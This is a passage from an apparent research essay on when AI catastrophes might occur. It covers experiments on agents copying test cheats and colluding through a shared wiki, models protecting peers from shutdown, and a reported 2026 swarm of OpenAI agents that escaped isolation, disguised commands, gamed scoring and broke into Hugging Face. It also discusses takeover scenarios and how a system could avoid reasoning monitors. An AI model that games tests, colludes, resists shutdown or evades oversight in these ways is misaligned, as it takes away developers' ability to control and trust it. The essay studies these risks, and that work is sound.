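Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the previous code of six neighbors, without labels. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and all other agents did so 2% of the time. Where the honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12% after the same three rounds. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055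 agents followed the rule.

Warnings worked much better before the system had labeled the cheat as accepted. In a smaller team, one chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. Once the label was in place, 82% of agents cheated despite such a warning. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

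The agents were copying one another rather than plotting together. They may have done so partly because a teammate's cheat showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. The results are better evidence that bad habits can spread through a group than that AI systems would unite against people.

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing collusion in *More than Independent*. They were partly responding to the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated through a shared message board. In their game, between 2 and 128 copies of a model take a four-question quiz. Each copy has the answers to two of the questions, and the rules forbid sharing. The copies can all write to a wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so two copies can exchange an answer only if both choose exactly the same page title.

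Tan and colleagues measured how often a copy answered correctly after finding a missing answer on another copy's page. Averaged over five models, this happened in 17% of possible cases with 2 copies, 39% with 16, and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate for individual models ranged from 13% to 93%.

In this game, a copy needs only one other copy to post the answer where it looks, and the honest copies can't prevent that. Numbers would matter differently in a plot that any member could ruin by telling people, so this result need not contradict the idea that large numbers make collusion harder. Variety did reduce collusion. When Tan and colleagues mixed two models, the two models' copies tended to choose different page titles, and the group colluded less than the weighted average of the single-model groups.

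It is less clear whether AI systems are especially loyal to one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that all eight models it named sometimes acted, without instructions, to protect another model from being shut down. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the behavior but found no significant difference when the peer was a human employee who might lose their job. That looks more like loyalty to colleagues in general than to other AI systems.

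Some of these mechanisms could carry over to superhuman systems. Copies of one model will probably keep making similar choices, and any shared record of work can spread bad methods along with good ones. The percentages are unlikely to carry over, since they vary enormously between present models, and Tan and colleagues found that more capable models didn't collude more. A superhuman system could also work out whether cooperation would benefit it and hide that cooperation from people, whereas Vaid's agents mostly copied what they saw. None of these experiments had separately owned systems compete with real power at stake, so they are better evidence about thousands of agents inside one company than about rival superhuman systems.

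### When every system obeys its owner

Even if developers solved alignment completely, so that every system did what its owner wanted, some owners might want terrible things. Suppose each person or group in control of a superhuman system has a 1% chance of ever ordering it to kill most of humanity, perhaps out of revenge or religious conviction. With five independent controllers, the chance that at least one gives the order is about 5%. With 300, it is about 95%. The other controllers could use their own systems to secure software, watch for new diseases and shut down the attack. Their success would again depend on how much harm one system could do before the rest stopped it.

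Even owners who want peace might attack first. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* imagines an owner telling its AI to hide, build self-copying factories, and improve itself until it has a weapon that will work. Other owners can't be sure that nobody is doing this, and whoever attacks first probably wins. The essay compares the situation to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players.

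An example shows why the number of owners matters. Suppose that for each of two owners peace is worth 50, striking first is worth 51, being struck first is worth 10, and striking at the same time is worth 20. Each does better by striking, whatever the other does. Suppose the prospect of retaliation then lowers the value of striking first to 45. Each will now hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. An owner who is 95% sure that its one rival will wait will also wait. With nine rivals, each 95% likely to wait independently of the others, the chance that all nine wait is only 63%, which is below two-thirds, so the owner will strike.

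The essay points out that humanity has so far survived a nuclear standoff, but one with only nine participants. It expresses hope that the first people to control such systems will see the danger, agree to stop others from building more, and share the benefits widely. That agreement would be easier to reach before the systems spread. But it would also put enormous power in a few hands, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that this could permanently impose one group's values on everyone.

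Threats of retaliation can start a war, as in the Flash War, Critch's story of a faulty weapons detector. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a second version in which people rather than machines decide whether to retaliate, but their government has publicly instructed them to destroy the enemy if the system reports an attack. Leaving the decision to people doesn't help if they believe the false report and follow the order. A slower war would leave more time to make peace, although Critch thinks it could also kill everyone if each side kept building more robots to hunt the other's citizens.

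Having more participants also makes accidental war more likely. Suppose each system that one country uses to monitor another has a one in 10,000 chance per year of producing a false alarm that leads to war. Two countries monitoring each other would have about a 1% chance of such a war over fifty years, while ten countries, each monitoring the other nine, would have about a 36% chance. Halving the error rate would reduce that to about 20%, as would disconnecting half of the systems from any threat to retaliate.

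## What a survivable first disaster would change

The danger after superhuman systems spread depends partly on what people have learned by then. If AI causes a serious disaster before the spread and humanity recovers, people might become careful enough to avoid a worse one later.

A survivable first disaster would reduce the risk of a later catastrophe only if it came early, people noticed it, they blamed the right cause, and they took effective action in time. Suppose the chances of these steps are 70%, 90%, 50% and 40%, each assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all four succeed is then about 13%. If success would cut the later risk from 40% to 10%, the expected risk falls by less than four points, to about 36%. A further 20% chance that the disaster makes governments race faster, raising the later risk to 55%, would bring the expected risk back up to about 39%.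 These numbers are invented, but they show how fairly good odds at each step can combine into poor odds overall.

### What makes a warning shot work

Some researchers who favor an immediate halt to frontier AI development have broken these steps into eight conditions for a successful warning shot:

- It is likely enough to happen at all.
- It comes while prevention is still possible.
- It makes a strong emotional impression.
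- It happens suddenly, so that people don't get used to it bit by bit.
- It surprises people enough to change their minds.
- People believe AI caused it.
- It makes them want less AI development rather than more.
- Somebody already has a workable policy and the standing to promote it.

A huge death toll isn't enough. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet countries have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic, even where the measures are affordable. The researchers apply most of their conditions to several possible AI disasters, with discouraging results:

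| Possible disaster | Why it could be a strong warning | Why it might not lead to limits on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pandemic that somebody creates with AI's help | Many people die in a short time | Nobody may be able to prove that AI helped, and governments would want AI to fight the disease |
| AI in military command | Officers see how much faster it makes them | Much of it is secret, it arrives gradually, and armies like the results |
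| Armed robots that fight or police people | The footage would be frightening | People may get used to them, blame the police or the manufacturer, or welcome fewer dead soldiers |
| Much better software for drones | A small force beats a far larger one | Governments would see a reason to invest |
| A cyberattack on power, water or fuel | It disrupts daily life, and investigators can often detect AI's role | Attacks may come to seem normal, and the obvious defense is more AI |

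A pandemic started with AI's help would be hard to trace back to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. An AI company could search its records for conversations that helped someone design the virus, but it might not have kept them, or might prefer to hide them. A severe pandemic could also keep governments busy for years while AI research continued.

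Cyberattacks draw more attention, especially if they affect ordinary people. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for gasoline. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but drew little attention outside the security field.

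The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response. Their standard is high, since they count only restraints on AI development that would make a real difference to existential risk. Someone who thinks better monitoring would be enough could count more of these disasters as useful warnings. They also leave an important case for later work, an AI system that escapes its developer's control. That case is closest to the failure they fear, and something like it happened in July 2026.

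### Whether people would learn the right lesson

*Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that a disaster people survive will almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, because a superintelligence wouldn't leave them a chance to recover. People could easily draw the wrong conclusion from such a disaster. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with AI, companies might say they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, companies might say a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

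Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies could find the real cause of a disaster. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced it to a probable wiring fault near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. The engineers understood every part of the spacecraft well enough to correct the design. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without learning what produced it.

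Yudkowsky and Soares also make two political comparisons. Before COVID-19, some experts worried about laboratories that deliberately make viruses more dangerous. The pandemic might have started with a laboratory leak, and even that possibility could have justified banning the riskiest research, but most of it continued. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already wanted one.

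The worry that a first disaster would teach the wrong lesson is strongest for misuse, where the AI does what a malicious person asks. A disaster caused by a weaker system pursuing its own goals would be a more relevant warning, especially if its developer planned to train stronger systems the same way.

### Why clumsy attacks might come first

A misaligned AI system might attack before it is able to win, though early arguments about AI risk often assumed it would wait. Companies now replace their models frequently, so a misaligned system may expect its successor to have different goals and decide to act now on a small chance of success. AI systems' abilities are also uneven. A system that is excellent at hacking but poor at predicting how governments will react might attack because it overrates its chances.

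In one simple simulation, the most overconfident system determines when the first attack comes. The simulation has 1,000 hostile AI systems, each of which needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance of defeating humanity. The systems don't know this, so each guesses how long it needs and attacks when that time is up. Their guesses average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The first attack typically comes after a little less than four years, from the system with the lowest guess.

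With only ten systems, the first attack typically comes after about seven and a half years, which is still too early, but with three it has a reasonable chance of coming on time. In another version, developers release better systems over five years, the necessary preparation falls from ten years to one, and the guesses become more accurate. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early.

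More caution would help the attackers only a little. If each of the 1,000 systems doubled its guess to be safe, the first attack would still come after seven or eight years. A more serious weakness of the simulation is its assumption that every system guesses independently. A thousand copies of one model would probably make similar guesses. If they all made the same guess, the chance that the first attack was premature would drop from near-certainty to 50%.

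This affects when such attacks are likely. A developer with the only superhuman system might run thousands of copies of it, but these would provide few independent chances of a blunder. The many weaker systems already in use would provide more, as would rival superhuman systems once competitors have them.

Very rapid improvement can also prevent a useful early failure. In a fifty-year version of the simulation, the first systems need 100 years to prepare and the last need only one. Even the most overconfident early systems are still preparing when a far better one arrives and makes an accurate plan. When the first systems need 70 years instead of 100, the first attack is premature again.

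Yudkowsky and Soares think that, as in the simulation, a failed attack would probably come from a weaker or more foolish system. The simulation's creator finds it absurd to think people would carry on as usual after surviving several attempts to conquer the world, and points out that the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect each attempt to look like a slightly worse version of old news.

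### When a weak system is enough

A fairly weak system might also cause a disaster that people don't survive. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an online essay, argues that most takeover stories need a brilliant AI because they assume a reasonably competent human defense. An AI slightly better than people might defeat a society that responds badly.

In the essay's main example, AI systems work with human sympathizers to develop a dangerous virus. The work is slow, takes many experiments and is partly public, but the people who care have no power to stop it. In other hypothetical examples, a government orders a company to turn off its safety filters, and a company rejects a safety method because it would add 2% to costs. The essay also describes a real case of carelessness at OpenAI, where an error reversed a training signal and a model learned to produce the sexually explicit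 text that reviewers had marked down. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

These examples make incompetence believable, but an embarrassing bug is far less severe than human extinction. One reader replied that an AI unable to improve itself is much less likely to kill everybody, and that AI research depends on many other things working. A disaster that wrecked chip factories or filled the internet with malicious code could stop AI development even if nobody learned anything from it. The damage would then reduce later risk, at least until people rebuilt.

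### How fixing small failures can postpone a large one

People might also respond competently to every small failure and still face a catastrophe. Suppose an AI that runs a factory learns to please its owners by colluding with the auditors, and reports high earnings for a quarter in which the factory earned nothing. The owners install more sensors and change the training to punish collusion, and the false reports stop.

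After the repairs, the AI may be serving its owners, or it may only have learned to avoid whatever the sensors detect. In the second case, its owners trust it more as it becomes more capable, and other companies install similar systems. By the time the systems can fool all the sensors at once, they run much more of the economy and people can no longer remove them. The repairs have then delayed the catastrophe until after the systems spread, and have given other kinds of misalignment more time to develop during training.

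Worse repairs might have led to a better outcome, because the factories would have kept failing in increasingly damaging ways and governments might have banned further development. This would be a poor reason to leave small failures alone, since they can hurt people and a ban might never come. Patching is the right approach if a long series of small corrections can eventually solve alignment. Otherwise, the delay is valuable only to the extent that researchers use it to find out why the failures happen.

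### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of 2026 partly test these ideas. In July, OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. It ran the models as separate agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some agents found a way to leave messages for others in a shared software service. They got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and later gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

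METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out an outside investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

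The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and many had impossible problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, and that 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems. But they believed the scoring software would also check their methods, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version didn't check methods, so the extra hacking gained them nothing.

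Finding the right cause took time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. A month later, METR found that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring worked. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions wouldn't have stopped agents that could already produce the answers. Soon after OpenAI's first report, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

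Its own investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details from their report. They used unreliable AI agents to do much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they assessed contained small passages where an agent disguised the commands it was running. A more capable system might leave investigators with much less reliable evidence.

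OpenAI was also slow to notice. A team there saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with the later problems didn't grasp what this meant. On July 4, heavy use by the agents crashed the software service. The security team closed one of the agents' routes to the internet and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. By July 8, the agents had a new message board and another route. OpenAI had repaired the service without correcting the agents' behavior, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

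Better precautions would probably have made a large difference. OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The models were also running without many of the protections in OpenAI's public products. Later tests showed that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make attacks on computer infrastructure over 100 times less likely.

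The incident fit several of the eight conditions for a warning shot. It was sudden, it came while people could still act, and OpenAI publicly confirmed that its models were responsible. Its emotional impact was weaker, since nobody died and OpenAI's customers lost no data. Still, it changed some minds. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how an employee of an AI safety organization, who had put the risk of doom at 5% to 15%, came to consider a serious loss of control the default outcome. But this person had followed the subject for years, so the change is little evidence about voters or politicians.

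### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and in August announced a pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the break-in and the possible hacking ability of an upcoming model, Astra, as reasons for the pause. The company also began to require monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

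These changes didn't prevent another escape. A research model gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The second incident therefore led OpenAI to address a more general cause, the connection between training and the internet.

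The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, other companies will have a financial reason to be more careful in internal tests. That could reduce the number of survivable incidents, but a lawsuit could not remedy a disaster that left no courts.

Anthropic's response is harder to link to the break-in. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes a September essay in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Amodei warned that a more capable version of the same swarm might soon be able to seize computers across the internet. On November 30, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei said no specific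 incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has estimated how much time such measures gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results, all of them uncertain:

| Measure | Estimated gain |
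| --- | --- |
| Anthropic delays one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A developer waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| The waiting period is 60 to 90 days | The same milestones come about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

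Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes the longer one for legislation. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the first figure, but even three days is only about 7% of six weeks. Other research continues while the pretraining run waits, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

Amodei calls the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since six weeks might erase much of any lead Anthropic has over its rivals but barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14-day wait, which he compares to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

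A survivable disaster that makes only the leading company more cautious would also shorten its lead. The risk of catastrophe before superhuman systems spread to competitors would fall, but some of that risk could return after they spread. Avoiding this would require an agreement among companies and countries. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international deal.

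A plan for a longer delay already existed. On July 9, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported an AI Futures Project proposal to put off superintelligence until 2040. The proposal would slow research, require more openness from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. In December, Lifland was still arguing for such a deal. Governments had taken smaller steps, including work on a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed this work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

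### From a cheating swarm to a takeover

The break-in is good evidence that AI can escape control in a clumsy and survivable way before any superhuman system exists. It also shows that a company can miss the early signs, patch the wrong problem and then, after enough embarrassment, make real changes without a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

The July attack is weaker evidence about an AI that wants power and can wait for it. The agents left thousands of messages describing their plans, and monitoring their reasoning could have exposed them. A superhuman system that understood this might avoid writing anything incriminating until it could win. Training agents to stop when a task is impossible could prevent a similar attack without affecting such a system.

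OpenAI's new rules also apply only to OpenAI. The company expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, by early 2027 anyone could download one about as capable as July's public models. They could run it on their own computers without monitoring its reasoning, and OpenAI's 35-second stop wouldn't work on it.

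## How lists of AI risk scenarios treat timing

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects published lists of the risks from AI, and its March 2026 version covers 74. The best-known lists mostly don't show whether people would lose control before or after superhuman systems spread, because they sort disasters by cause, by who is responsible or by the kind of harm, and the same cause can operate at either stage.

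### Seven stories of takeover

The most useful comparison for studying timing covers seven well-known stories in which AI takes over. AI safety researchers sorted the stories by whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what wrong goals the systems have. The researchers also considered when and how each takeover becomes irreversible.

Four of the stories are the Production Web, its fast version, Kokotajlo's gradual takeoff with a single winner, and one in which AI-run factories learn to fool their owners' sensors. A fifth, "brain in a box", is the classic story of a single AI that rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. The other two come from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which describes one catastrophe that ends "with a whimper" and another "with a bang".

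In the whimper scenario, AI becomes extremely good at reaching goals that people can measure, which differ slightly from the goals they care about. Police forces reduce reported crime, partly by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Investors who want to improve the world end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have done so. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct. Countries that slow down fall behind. Most people do get richer for a time, so well-informed observers can disagree about whether anything is wrong, and they may never all agree that something is.

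Christiano's "bang" scenario starts with AI systems that seek influence. These systems do well in training because that gains them influence, and giving more power to systems that seem nice only teaches them to seem nice. Society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from a collapse than from good behavior. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many others. Afterward, people would face many influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

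In the table, we place each story in one of the four orderings. Most placements are judgements, because the stories rarely specify whether the systems are fully superhuman when people lose control.

| Story | When people lose control | Ordering | How firm the placement is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain in a box | Once the AI has gone through an intelligence explosion | Existential failure before the spread | Firm, since no rival has a comparable system |
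| Production Web, fast version | By the second year | Takeover by particular systems after the spread | Fairly firm, though competition also drives the story |
| Production Web | At some unnoticed moment, as people become dependent | Catastrophe after the spread in which no single system fails | A judgement, since people might become dependent on weaker software |
| Whimper | Gradually, with no single moment | Catastrophe after the spread in which no single system fails | A judgement, for the same reason |
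| Fooled sensors | By the time machines can defeat all the sensors at once | Takeover by particular systems after the spread | A judgement, since nearly all the systems behave alike and none is the culprit |
| Bang | During a crisis, before any intelligence explosion | Takeover by particular systems after the spread | A judgement, since the systems may not be superhuman yet |
| Gradual takeoff with one winner | When one system can defeat all opposition | Takeover by a particular system after the spread | A judgement, since the rivals have capable AI that may not be superhuman |

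None of the seven scenarios fits the remaining ordering, a survivable incident before the spread, because all of them end in takeover. Incidents do occur along the way, and the researchers expect more of them in some scenarios than in others, depending on what is captured by the cameras, reports and statistics that training uses to judge a system. In the whimper scenario, these give a rich picture of human life, so the systems have to keep many things looking good. They might even leave some people alone, with odds of perhaps 50:50, because hiding everyone's death would be too hard. In the Production Web, training rewards little except output. The systems have less to hide, so they cause more visible accidents and can take control at a lower level of ability.

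Incidents can also make a later takeover easier. In a variant that the researchers call "compounding disasters", an AI adviser misleads a government into terrible decisions, or autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can destroy the weapons. Each disaster weakens society further, until fairly modest AI systems can take over. A list that recorded only the takeover would leave out the disasters that helped cause it.

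The researchers also rank the slow stories by how soon the point of no return comes. Other things being equal, it comes later in the whimper than when systems fool their sensors, sooner in the Production Web, and probably sooner still in the bang. "Sooner" here mainly means at a lower level of ability, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether a catastrophe would come before or after superhuman systems spread to rivals. Suppose systems with crude goals can take control at a level the leading developer reaches in 2032, and systems with better goals only at a level it reaches in 2035. If rivals have comparable superhuman systems from 2033, the crude goals lead to a catastrophe before the spread and the better ones to a catastrophe after it. If rivals have them from 2031, both catastrophes come after the spread.

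In Christiano's account, the order depends on how fast takeoff is. Both of his stories assume that many people are using AI, which he thinks is less likely the faster takeoff goes. With a fast enough takeoff, the same problems would arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. So knowing that a system seeks influence by seeming nice isn't enough to tell whether a catastrophe it caused would come early or late.

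He has also suggested when the gradual scenarios become irreversible. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he said it is too late once people have delegated all this work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". By then, AIs would be doing nearly everything in the world, would not want the change reversed, and could stop anyone who tried to reverse it. On this view, the point of no return comes before anything visibly fails, perhaps by years.

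In a survey, leading researchers in AI safety and governance assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among possible causes. On average, they gave about 16% to a lone superintelligence, 18% to Christiano's "whimper", 16% to his "bang", 26% to war or misuse, and 25% to everything else. The 16% for a lone superintelligence and the 34% for Christiano's two stories do not measure early and late risk, because war, misuse and "everything else" make up about half the total and could come at either stage. Christiano's stories might also happen early, for the reason he gives.

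### Sudden or gradual, early or late

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative catastrophe results from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system, whose effects spread through almost everything at once and keep accelerating in the same direction. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems that each disrupt only part of society, such as the news or the labor market. The disruptions then interact and gradually reduce society's ability to repair itself.

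Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts. Rival blocs led by the United States and China have split the world economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with domestic crises to organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

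Nothing in this story requires a superhuman system. If civilization never recovered, the point of no return would come before superhuman systems had spread, so this gradual catastrophe, with many causes, would count as early risk. A sudden catastrophe can likewise come late, as the table shows:

| | Before superhuman systems spread | After they spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive | A lone superhuman system overpowers everyone | Five companies have superhuman systems, and one of the five releases a virus that kills everyone |
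| Accumulative | Kasirzadeh's collapse in 2040 | The Production Web |

Kasirzadeh's graph of decisive and accumulative risk has no units on its time axis and is only meant to show how the two differ in shape. The distinction is useful for choosing safeguards. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development for decisive risk, and a network of monitors in different sectors for accumulative risk. But a government that expected danger only after superhuman systems had spread to competing actors could still need both.

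The 2040 story also raises the question of whether civilization would recover. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly reach all the others. This makes a global collapse more believable, but it doesn't show that it would be permanent. If survivors rebuilt over a century, the same blackout and wars would be a survivable incident before superhuman systems spread to competing actors.

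### Chin's seven dimensions

Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of giving it a single label. The descriptions of sudden and gradual loss of control look like this:

| Dimension | What it records | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Whether anyone means to do harm | Variable | Unintentional |
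| Competency | Whether AI does harm by succeeding or by failing | Competent | Competent or variable |
| Entity | Whether people, AI or both create the risk | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several interacting agents cause the harm | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Whether the causes form a simple chain or a complex system with feedback | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm goes beyond those directly involved | Internalized | Internalized |
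| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of one | First-order | First-order or variable |

Chin gives two answers for gradual loss of control, one in the discussion and the other in the summary. Chin's example is a case of gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford basic necessities. This is multi-agent because no single system causes it, and non-linear because it depends on how deeply AI has become part of a complex society.

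The "order" dimension separates direct effects from the effects that follow from them, regardless of whether failure comes before or after superhuman systems spread. If automation causes mass unemployment, the unemployment is a first-order effect, and any political collapse that follows from it is a second-order effect. Both could happen before any company has a superhuman system, or long after ten companies do.

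Polarity is easier to mistake for the number of competitors. It records how many agents cause the harm, which can be very different from how many actors have deployed comparable systems. The roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages before and during the Hugging Face break-in all belonged to OpenAI, so an incident can be multi-agent without any spread. A single agent can also cause the harm after systems have spread. If only one superhuman system exists and it kills everyone, Chin's scheme classifies the event as single-agent, linear and first-order. If five companies have such systems and one of those systems kills everyone while the others do nothing, the classification is the same on all seven dimensions.

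We also can't tell from a scenario's linearity at what stage it would happen, or even how fast. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off the American stock market. The crash took minutes, but traders had spent years adopting the software that made it possible.

Another classification that Chin describes comes a little closer, because it records how advanced the AI is (narrow, young or mature) and whose agency is involved (people, AI, both, many agents or none). This would distinguish Kasirzadeh's collapse from a takeover by a mature AI, but it wouldn't show whether the mature AI had rivals that took no part in the disaster.

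### Who is responsible

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort societal-scale harms by accountability. They ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology, which leads to six types:

- Type 1, diffusion of responsibility: no unified group is mainly accountable for creating the AI.
- Type 2, bigger than expected: its creators didn't expect it to have a major effect on society.
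- Type 3, worse than expected: they expected a major effect but not a substantial risk.
- Type 4, willful indifference: they knew about the risk and went ahead without intending harm.
- Type 5, criminal weaponization: they intended harm and weren't mainly acting for a government.
- Type 6, state weaponization: they intended harm and were acting for a government.

Every harm fits somewhere in the classification because each question has only two possible answers. Critch and Russell point out that covering every harm doesn't by itself make a classification useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it wouldn't help anyone. They chose accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and what kind of policy might prevent them.

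Type 1 includes the Production Web, a catastrophe that comes after the spread, but it also includes the 2010 flash crash, which involved no superhuman system and did damage that people were able to reverse. Another of its examples could happen with quite ordinary AI. Employers and police use the same free software to predict who will be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, some of them turn to theft, and the resulting arrests seem to confirm the predictions.

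The other five types don't depend on the number of rivals either. If a company expects its superhuman system to transform society safely and the system takes over instead, the failure is Type 3 whether the company has the only such system or four competitors have their own. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee knows that Agent-4 may be dangerous and votes to keep using it, which looks like Type 4 and still would if DeepCent had caught up a year earlier. Critch and Russell's questions can help determine whom to hold responsible in both cases, but not when superhuman systems would spread to competitors.

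### Before and after deployment

Slattery and colleagues do record timing. They extracted 1,725 risks from the lists they collected and found enough information to code 1,480 of them by who or what causes the risk, whether it is intentional, and when it occurs. About 13% occur before the AI is deployed and 62% after. The remaining 25% span both periods or have no clear date.

These figures count how often the lists mention a risk, so a minor privacy leak and human extinction have equal weight. They are therefore not evidence that most of the danger comes after superhuman systems spread. Slattery and colleagues say that the right balance would depend on how frequent and severe the risks are, which they did not assess. They also warn that too much attention to deployed systems could lead people to overlook dangers that arise during development.

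Deployment of one system is also a different event from the spread of superhuman systems to competing actors. A catastrophe would come after deployment but before the spread if a developer released the world's only superhuman system to the public in March and it took over in May, when the nearest rival was still seven months from building one. It would come after the spread but before deployment of the system that causes it if four companies already ran superhuman systems and a fifth trained a much stronger one, which escaped and took over before its release.

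Even the date of deployment can be unclear. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only inside the company, so people could disagree about whether it has been deployed. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their categories simplify how developers work, since companies now release, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles.

Their separate list of 24 kinds of risk includes competition between developers. It also includes risks from interacting AI systems, which only 7% of the lists they examined mention. They didn't record how one risk affects another, so a database built this way can include both a laboratory accident and a later takeover, but not whether the accident made governments more careful or left them too weak to respond.

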